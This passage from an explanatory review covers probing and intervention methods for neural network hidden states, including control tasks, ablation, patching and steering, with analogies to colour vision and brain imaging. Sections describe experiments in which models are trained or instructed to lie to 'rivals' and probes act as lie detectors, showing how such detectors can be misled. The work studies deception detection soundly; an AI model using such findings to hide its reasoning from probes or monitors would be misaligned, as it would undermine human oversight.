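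where f(R)[T] is the probability that f gives to the true value, and H_V(T) is the best score when the predictors receive a constant instead of R. If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information.

With a restricted V, processing can increase V-information. Suppose two independent switches, a and b, are each equally likely to be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and T is 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. The switches determine T, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But no weighted sum of a and b separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so the best linear probe gives each answer a probability of one half, and the V-information is zero. If a layer then adds the product ab, which a linear probe cannot compute from a and b, the weighted sum a + b − 2ab equals T. A linear probe can now predict T with certainty, so the V-information rises to 1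 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

Limiting the probe does not always exclude the task, though. Suppose a hidden state merely keeps the six digits of "327+471" as six numbers. A linear probe could give each candidate digit c the score

2cx − c², where x = (sum of the two numbers)/100 − 0.495

The sum is a weighted sum of the six digits, so a linear probe can compute this score, and the candidate nearest to x always scores highest. Here the sum is 798 and x is 7.485. The digit 7 scores 55.79, 8 scores 55.76 and the others score less, so the probe correctly answers 7. The same weights give the right hundreds digit for every sum below 1,000. A linear probe can therefore add if the network supplies the digits in a convenient form, and it would be right whether or not the network had added anything.

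This is why the definition of decodability needs a baseline B, such as the word embeddings at the network's input. A property is decodable from R in the useful sense when probes from V predict it better from R than from B. Hewitt shows that subtracting the baseline's accuracy can mislead. If a four-word text contains "record" once as a noun and once as a verb, a probe on context-free embeddings gives both occurrences the same tag and gets three of the four words right, or 75 per cent. If a hidden state is blank except when a word has an unusual part of speech for that word, a probe on it gets only the remaining word right, or 25 per cent. The hidden state then appears 50 points worse than the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

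Conditional probing gives the second probe both sources at once:

gain = performance on R and B together − performance on B alone

In the example this is 100 − 75, or 25 points. If performance is measured in bits, the gain estimates the V-information that R adds to B. Hewitt applied the method to RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, using the input embeddings as the baseline. Part-of-speech information that the embeddings did not supply remained accessible much deeper in the network than ordinary comparisons had suggested. The pattern across layers hardly changed for named entities and sentence sentiment.

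### Control tasks, random networks and description length

A probe can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much their probes could memorise. The real task was to label English words with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

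| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one has enough capacity to learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3 per cent is weaker evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. No probe can score 100 per cent on the control, because some test words never occurred in training. If these made up 5 per cent of the test text and guessing the most common tag were right for 14 per cent of them, the maximum score would be 95 + 0.14 × 5 = 95.7 per cent.

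Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) than those on the first but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity was easier to recover there. Conditional probing later supported part of this explanation. When Hewitt gave both probes the input embeddings, the first layer's lead shrank by about half.

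Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table with no trained weights would do as well as possible on the control task. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity conflicts with other evidence. Its method replaces the added classifier with a prompting task, and comparisons with random models suggested that this method learned little by itself. Yet it scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method tested. The paper's explanation is that random tags depend on the word's identity, which the hidden states encode. If so, a good control score is partly due to the network as well as the probe.

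Researchers still use control tasks, with labels designed to test for shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

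Another check keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with a copy that has random weights. Researchers run the same inputs through the copy, train the same kind of probe on its hidden states, and compare the scores. The copy's hidden states still carry information about the input, and its random combinations can make some properties easier to extract, so its score shows how much a probe can achieve without anything the network learned. Hewitt and Liang cite a finding by Zhang and Bowman (2018) that trained and random networks are easier to tell apart when the probe has few examples, probably because memorising takes more examples than learning a rule that the hidden states already make simple.

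Description length turns this observation into a measurement. Suppose two people have the same 1,000 hidden states, but only one has the yes-or-no labels and must send them to the other. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each. Both people then train the same probe on those 100, and each further label takes −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. If that probability is always 0.9, the remaining 900 labels take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the hidden states are harder to learn from and the probability is only 0.6, the total is 763. In practice, they would retrain the probe at intervals. Both sets of hidden states might end with equally accurate probes, but the total would still be higher for the set that required more examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tests such measures on the control tasks with a large probe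 known for its low selectivity, and argues that they remove the need to tune the probe by hand.

### Information that the task does not need

A probe may pass all of these checks and find information that is irrelevant to the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) studied networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that a grammatical property, such as verb tense, could not help with the decision. Probes could still recover the property from the trained networks.

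Much of the information the probes found came from the word embeddings, which had been trained separately before the networks were trained on the task. In further experiments with artificial data, the networks encoded properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task. Information that doesn't hurt performance can remain in a network, so finding a property at some layer is poor evidence that training put it there because it helped with the task.

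Information irrelevant to the task can still be present in a model's word scores. *What do your logits know?* gives models pictures of simple solids in eight colours and asks for a one-word answer to whether each picture contains a certain object, such as a yellow sphere. It then tests whether linear probes can predict the object's colour at several stages in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would be right 12 per cent of the time.

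| What the probe receives | Colour identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 85% |
| The two scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% |
| The 30 to 40 highest word scores | 84% |

The two scores that decide the reply contain almost no information about colour, but small variations in the scores of words the model will not print are enough to identify it. The question often mentions the colour, which makes it easier to recover. Probes could also predict the target's size and material when the question had not mentioned them. They were less accurate for the other objects in the scene. Across the three models tested, probes on the best hidden states were 56 to 87 per cent accurate for attributes where chance was 50 per cent.

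These differences do not change whether the model answers "yes", so they have no effect on the printed reply, just as a fourth cone adds no colour distinctions if no channel separates its signal. They could still matter to someone who sees the scores. In a simulation where a user sees only the 20 highest scores for each reply, as some commercial services allow, probes identified the colour 37 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on how many words they tracked. Whether anything reads a signal therefore depends on whether the output includes the scores or only the printed reply.

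### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe's training labels don't always settle which property it predicts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and another player asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
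|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher who wants a lie detector trains a probe for the secret bit on conversations with allies, in which the model is honest. The labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are identical there, so training on either would produce the same probe. In conversations with rivals the labels are opposites, so if the probe has an AUROC of q for the truth, it must have 1 − q for the prescribed answer, whatever the model's hidden states are like.

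In a Gemma model that lied to rivals every time, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the last layer, which means it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. Probes that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The truth here depends on the prescribed answer and on who is asking, in the same either-or combination as the two switches. No weighted sum of those two could fit the labels, so the hidden state must also contain something else that tracks the secret bit.

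The second set of probes was trained on about twice as many examples and had labelled examples of lying, which a real lie detector might lack. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Because the prompt contains the bit, the probe may also be reading a copy of the input.

A variant of the game addresses the possible copying by not stating the bit in the prompt. The prompt instead gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, for example that the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. The bit depends on the combination of which queue is longer and which way round the rule is, so a linear probe cannot compute it from those two facts. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe for a stated bit succeeded by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later layers had computed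 the bit, although this model deceived rivals only part of the time.

Testing a probe on held-out examples does not reveal the ambiguity if those examples are ambiguous in the same way. Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model under one set of instructions. One had been trained under those instructions and the other under different ones. Neither made any errors with allies, but with rivals their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986. The probes would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the model, even though they received identical hidden states.

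### The case for linear probes

Linear probes take little compute and have relatively little capacity to memorise. The way transformers are built is another argument for using them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) starts from the fact that several parts of a transformer act on the hidden state through linear maps. The final matrix computes word scores linearly, and an attention block copies information linearly from one position to another once it has computed how much to take from each.

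Suppose one of these parts responds to a hidden state h only through a weighted sum w·h. Two hidden states with the same w·h then affect it identically, even if they differ in other ways. For the part to detect that a text is about France, both "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and "France" must produce a suitable value of w·h. The information must therefore lie along the same direction in every context, where a linear probe can find it. Saurez and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the information may occupy a small set of directions instead of one.

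To test what happens without a linear readout, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with a nonlinear network in place of its final matrix. Its task was to divide numbers modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 per cent. With some other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. A network can therefore use information that a linear probe misses, if the part that reads it is nonlinear. Ordinary transformers also have nonlinear steps, and they exclude some of these from their result, including the calculation of how much weight attention gives each position.

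The argument shows that a linear probe can find any feature that a linear map reads, but it does not show that some part of the network reads every feature a linear probe finds. The theorem applies only to features that are linearly decodable by definition, and a hidden state with thousands of numbers has far more possible directions than the later layers respond to strongly.

Colour vision shows that information can be linearly decodable even if the system doesn't use it. A weak tetrachromat has four types of cone, but her visual system does not make the comparison L' − (M + L)/2. This comparison is a weighted sum of cone responses, so a linear probe on her cones could compute it. Opponent channels are also weighted sums, at least approximately, so a channel with the right weights could carry the fourth signal, but none of her three channels has those weights. Linear decodability therefore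 shows only that a simple readout would be enough to recover the information.

### The same dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists trained decoders on brain activity well before researchers did the same with language models. In a typical experiment, a person looks at pictures while a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen at thousands of points in the brain. The experimenters train a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict from these measurements what kind of picture the person saw. If the classifier succeeds using measurements from one region, they may conclude that the region represents the difference between, say, faces and houses.

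Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum: if experimenters can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false. A classifier uses any difference in the data that improves its predictions, so its success does not show which difference it used or whether the rest of the brain responds to that difference.

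Defenders of the dictum make an argument similar to the one from transformer architecture. A neuron that receives input from a region can be approximated as taking a weighted sum of that input, so whatever a linear classifier extracts should be available to such a neuron. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reply that a classifier's success does not show that any neuron has those weights. Unlike probes on networks, brain scanners measure blood flow as a substitute for neural activity, so the classifier might pick up a pattern that exists in the measurements but not in any signal that one neuron sends to another.

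They propose connecting the decoder with behaviour. A linear classifier places each pattern of activity at some distance from the boundary between its two categories. If people are quicker to classify the pictures whose patterns lie farther from the boundary, the decoded information is more likely to guide their responses. Such a correlation is better evidence than the decoder's accuracy alone, but it has another possible explanation. A clear photograph of a face might produce both a distinctive pattern in the region and a fast response, even if the response depended on activity somewhere else.

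## How to tell whether a network uses what a probe finds

Besides correlating decoded information with a neural network's behaviour, researchers can stop the computation at a chosen layer, change the hidden state, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If the output changes, the later layers respond to something in the part the researchers changed.

For information to count as used, the output must also change in the way the information predicts, because almost any large change to a hidden state will disturb the output somehow. Suppose a probe can tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If switching the hidden state from singular to plural makes the network write "lock" instead of "locks", the network uses the information. Gibberish would show only that the hidden state affects the output.

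### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component or direction. Let w be a probe's weights, scaled to length 1, so that its score for a hidden state h is w·h. The state

h − (w·h)w

has a score of zero and is otherwise the same as h. If h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the score is 2, and ablation produces (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.

Patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Researchers run the network on "The boy with the keys" and save its hidden states. They then run it on "The boys with the keys" and replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. If the network now continues with "locks" instead of "lock", the copied state was enough to switch the verb.

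In steering, researchers add a direction v to the hidden state, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h + αv

With the numbers above, adding 3w to h gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the probe's score from 2 to 5. Researchers often compare the effect on the network's output with that of adding a random vector of the same length, because any change of that size might alter the output.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removing information tests whether it contributes to a behaviour, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

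### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) followed up ordinary probes with ablation to find out which grammatical properties BERT's final choice of a word depends on. Ablating one direction is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

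When its input included the right word, BERT named it about 94 per cent of the time before anything was removed. The table shows its accuracy after removing each property, and after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
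| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe detects phrase boundaries far better than guessing would, yet removing information about them does not make BERT perform worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries at an earlier stage and so doesn't need them in its last step. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing information at random lowered it by 0.4.

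The results for grammatical relations are harder to interpret. INLP removed 738 directions from hidden states of only 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. This restored most or all of the lost accuracy for the other properties, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 74 per cent, so INLP must have removed other information too.

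*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with LEACE. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property, and here it needed 12 to 45 directions instead of hundreds.

| Words right after removal (%) | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
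|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In this repetition, random removal did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so the INLP results for those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. The LEACE results are evidence of use, and they also show that most of the original collapse was collateral damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. Collateral damage is less of a worry there because removing that information did no harm, but BERT's hidden states may have kept some information about phrases in a form that linear classifiers miss.

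An ideal intervention would change all of the target property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two demands into measurements. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which the verb should agree with "boy" and ignore "keys". After changing the hidden state to make the subject plural, they applied new probes that had played no part in the intervention. Completeness (C) is the probability that the new probe for the subject gives to "plural". Selectivity (S) is 1 if the prediction for the other noun stays the same, and falls towards 0 as that prediction moves. They combined the two as

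reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. If completeness is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.6, reliability is about 0.69.

None of the methods tested on BERT in that study was reliable at every layer. Methods that erase a property, such as amnesic probing, were far less reliable than methods that change it to a different value, and the more reliable methods had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since reported perfect completeness for a newer method on a Llama and a Pythia model. But completeness is itself measured with a new probe, so a perfect score means that this probe finds only the new value. Later layers may still respond to traces of the old value that the probe cannot detect.

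### Why the best detector may be a poor lever

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and texts with some property have an average of (1, 0) while texts without it have an average of (0, 0). The difference between the averages is Δμ = (1, 0), so the property has no effect on the second number on average. Suppose also that within each group both numbers have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9:

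Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The linear probe that best separates the groups has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, which here is (1, −0.9)/0.19, so the probe points along (1, −0.9). Its second weight is large even though the second number has the same average in both groups.

The second number is useful because it is correlated with the noise in the first. If both are unusually high, the first is probably high by chance, and the probe subtracts most of the excess. With the first number alone, the groups' average scores are 1 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 1. With the weights (1, −0.9), the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19, a standard deviation of 0.44. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of correctly ranking two random texts, one from each group, rises from 76 to 95 per cent.

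The same weights are a bad choice for steering. Adding (1, 0) to an average text without the property produces an average text with it. Adding (1, −0.9) also lowers the second number by 0.9. Among texts whose first number is 1, the second has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the result is about two standard deviations from the average. If later layers use the second number for something else, this change will disturb that use too.

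Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far to ignore the covariance. In the example above, w is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9). With λ = 1 this is (1, −0.45), with λ = 9 it is (1, −0.09), and as λ grows it approaches the plain difference between the averages. The researchers tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering direction. To keep a direction from doing well just by pushing harder, they compared all of them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

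For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The plain difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe, but directions close to it steered best. In a sweep over ten depths, three models and both concepts, the best steering range either coincided with the best probing range or lay further toward the plain difference in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the plain difference, but for sentiment the two were about equally effective. These directions all come from the formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to probes trained step by step.

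A probe's direction can therefore fail as a lever even when the network uses the property it detects.

### Which directions the output responds to

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculate how much the output responds to a small step from a particular hidden state h. Let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each word's score changes with each number in h. A small step v then changes the scores by about Jv. Let p be the list of word probabilities, and let F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the matrix that converts small changes in scores into changes in probabilities. The sensitivity matrix is

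G = JᵀFJ

The quantity vᵀGv is the variance of the score changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability. If a step raises every score by the same amount, the variance is zero and the softmax function's probabilities don't change. For a step of strength α, Shafran and Geva predict a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½α²vᵀGv between the word probabilities before and after the step. The measured divergences agreed closely with this prediction for steps in 64 random directions at 14 strengths.

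If vᵀGv is zero and α is small, then h and h + αv are metamers for the rest of the network when it predicts the next word. The direction v corresponds to a change in cone responses that doesn't affect any of the three colour channels. In the simple model of a weak tetrachromat's channels, the same change is invisible under every light, but a network's insensitive directions vary with the text because J and p do.

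To study a particular concept, Shafran and Geva add up the probabilities of the words that express it. If r is a list with 1 for each of those words and 0 for the rest, a small step v changes the total by about

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(Jv, r)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation again weight each word by its probability. They call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

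Suppose a network's vocabulary has three words, "cannot" and "won't" with probability 0.1 each and "sure" with 0.8, and the concept is refusal. Responsiveness is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.4. If a step raises the scores of both refusal words by 1 and leaves "sure" alone, capacity is also 0.4 and alignment is 1. The product of the three is 0.16, so a tenth of that step should raise the probability of refusal from 0.2 to 0.216, which matches the exact result to three decimals. A step that raises only the score of "sure" has an alignment of −1 and makes refusal less likely. If the refusal words had a total probability of 0.001, responsiveness would be about 0.03, and small steps would barely change the probability of refusal.

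Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To see how widely sensitivity spreads, they used the eigenvalues λᵢ of G, which give the sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions, and computed

effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective dimension would be k if sensitivity were equal in k directions and zero in the others. The medians were 24.8 for Gemma, 47.2 for Llama, 30.1 for Mistral and 23.3 for Qwen, or roughly 1 per cent of the numbers in a hidden state. Early layers had effective dimensions of 8 to 13, and late layers 37 to 97. The other directions can still matter, since the effective dimension can be small even when many directions have a weak influence, and a direction that has little effect in one text may matter in another.

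Responsiveness limited what steering could do. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Alignment varied greatly with context. In early layers, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different texts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they were more similar, but a direction taken from another text still had at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best direction for the text itself.

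One prompt reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity is highest at the final position, where the model is about to name the colour, but adding the direction for green there has an alignment of only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Adding it at the earlier word has a first-order effect 3.2 times as large, so an experimenter who steered only at the final position would underestimate how much the direction matters.

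In a larger test on 16,000 passages of web text, Shafran and Geva sorted cases by whether each factor was high or low. Low capacity alone reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could make the concept less likely. When all three were low, steering had almost no effect.

They then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, on average, over many texts. These probes detected the concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4 per cent, against 93.8 for ordinary probes. On a score that combines fluency with expression of the concept, they steered better than ordinary probes by a median of 17 per cent in Llama, 23 in Mistral, 57 in Qwen and 118 in Gemma. Much of this gain only brought them level with the plain difference between averages, which often steered about as well. The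 small loss of accuracy is more informative, because it shows that most of what the ordinary probes detected was also available in directions the output responds to, although those probes had put much of their weight on other directions.

### A network that counts

Patching can reveal information that a probe finds but the network does not use, and hidden states that affect its output although a probe finds little in them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles, which it did without error. This type of network divides an image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each, along with a summary state from which it produces its answer.

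The researchers used pairs of images that differed in the number of objects. In one experiment, they took the hidden state of a square from an image with two objects and copied it to the same position in an image with one. The square looked identical in both images, but copying its hidden state in the middle layers changed the network's answer from 1 to 2.

| Hidden state | Does a linear probe find the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
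|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | weakly | yes |
| Object patches, final layers | yes, above 90% | no |
| Summary state, middle layers | yes, about 90% | no |
| Summary state, final layers | yes | yes |

The final object patches are the closest parallel so far to an unread cone signal. They contain the count, but by then little or no attention remains to carry it to the summary state. In the middle layers, by contrast, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the summary state, which would replace the patched-in value. In that case, patching has no effect because the network computes the count again, even if it would otherwise have used the earlier version.

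The middle object patches show that a weak probe result does not rule out influence on the network's answer either. These patches probably do not carry a finished count. When an image was reduced from three objects to one, patching in the remaining object's state from the full image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images on this one network and describe their account of the mechanism as preliminary.

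### A probe for truth

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a successful probe affect the model's output. They told a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters to answer factual questions incorrectly, with "True" or "False". A published probe separated true statements from false ones in the model's hidden states with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a list of 16,384. They ranked these features once by how closely each pointed along the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

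Ablating 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27 per cent of the answers. Ablating 54 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips did not come from the model breaking down. The gap was narrower when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of the answers, the probe-only features 8.5 per cent and random features 1.0 per cent.

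Part of this gap is built into the method, because the shared features had to rank high for their effect on the answer. Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18 per cent of answers, so what the probe detects does affect the model's answers. Ablating 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, which reflects both how active a feature is and where it points, flipped 17.6 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for 16 chosen by direction alone. The probe was a reasonable guide once activity was included, because ablating a rarely active feature changes little, however well it lines up with the probe.

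In one test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The removal made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not that answer was correct, so these flips did not make it more honest.

### Graded tests on a robot model

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into three grades. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new examples like those it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also predicts it correctly after experimenters change the inputs the property depends on. It is steerable if writing a new value into the hidden state makes the model act as though that value were real.

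They applied the tests to π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on an early layer predicted progress, the fraction of the task still to be done, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But when they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" while the robot still moved the pear, the probe's prediction hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to track the movement in the images regardless of the instruction.

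The researchers then trained a probe on a later layer, adding examples with mismatched instructions, which they labelled as no progress. The new probe distinguished the right instruction from the wrong one but was much less accurate on ordinary examples, with an R² of only 0.33. Strong decodability therefore required new training data and a different layer.

To test steering, they moved the early hidden state along the probe's weights w by

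(change in progress / ‖w‖²) w

which shifts the probe's prediction by exactly the chosen amount. Probes on later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's planned movements did not come to resemble those from a later stage of the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is not steerable. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it used the early probe, which had ignored the instruction, and did not try the later one. The covariance example gives another reason for caution, since a probe's weights may be a poor direction in which to push.

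### When interventions mislead

A hidden state might hold two copies of a fact, a and b, which are both 1 when the fact is true and 0 when it is false. If the next layer responds when a + b is greater than 0.5, ablating one copy (setting it to 0) has no effect, because when the fact is true the other copy still exceeds the threshold. Only ablating both shows that the network uses the fact. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduces this problem by removing every direction that a linear classifier can find, but another position in the text may hold a further copy, or a later layer may compute the fact again.

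Failed steering is also weak evidence that information goes unused. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a Llama model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7 per cent from always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such failures on 1,273 questions, and none improved its accuracy. Yet erasing the failure direction with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures made almost no difference, so the direction was connected to something the model needed.

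That result shows that the direction affects the model, but not that the model uses information about this particular kind of failure. Most of the direction overlapped with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so the erasure may have harmed the model by removing that difference instead.

A steering experiment that fails needs a control in which steering should succeed. As a control, Liu steered the same model towards refusing requests, which worked. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in a small Gemma model that separated paper gains and losses from realised ones, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. Steering along it did not reliably change the model's bets. In their control, the model only had to label each scenario as "paper" or "realised". Strong steering towards "realised" raised that label's share only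 from 14 to 20 per cent, and accuracy stayed near chance. Since steering barely changed the model's answers to a direct question about the distinction, its failure to change the bets is weak evidence about whether the model uses the distinction when betting.

Patching can err in the other direction and make unused information appear to be used. Suppose a network's state contains two numbers. The first is 1 when some fact is true and 0 when it is false, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher who believes that the direction (1, 1) represents the fact copies only the component along that direction from a run where the fact is true, with state (1, 0), into one where it is false, with state (0, 0). The patched state is (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, but the researcher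 may conclude that the network uses the fact. Copying the whole state (1, 0) would have left the second number at 0 and the output unchanged, so comparing a partial patch with a full one can expose the error.

Steering may have a similar problem whenever it produces states that do not occur naturally. Liu cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues (2026) that steered hidden states fall outside the set that prompts can produce. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, strong steering shifted probability to words that had been very unlikely, most clearly in Llama and Mistral, but the text was no longer fluent at that strength. Such an effect shows how the later layers respond to an unusual state, which may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary text.

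### A colour outside the natural range

Vision scientists have carried out a comparable intervention on the eye. The sensitivity curve of M cones lies between those of the S and L cones and is completely overlapped by them, so any light that excites M cones also excites at least one of the other classes. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to excite M cones alone by aiming a laser at individual cells.

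Fong and colleagues first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in a small patch of each observer's retina and identified each cone's class. During the experiment, an infrared camera tracked the eye's movements while a laser delivered 100,000 tiny doses of light per second to the targeted cones. Scientific American's *This Impossible New Color Is So Rare* describes the light as reaching only M cones. But Fong and colleagues estimate that, of the light cones absorbed, about a third went to the targeted cones and the rest to neighbouring ones.

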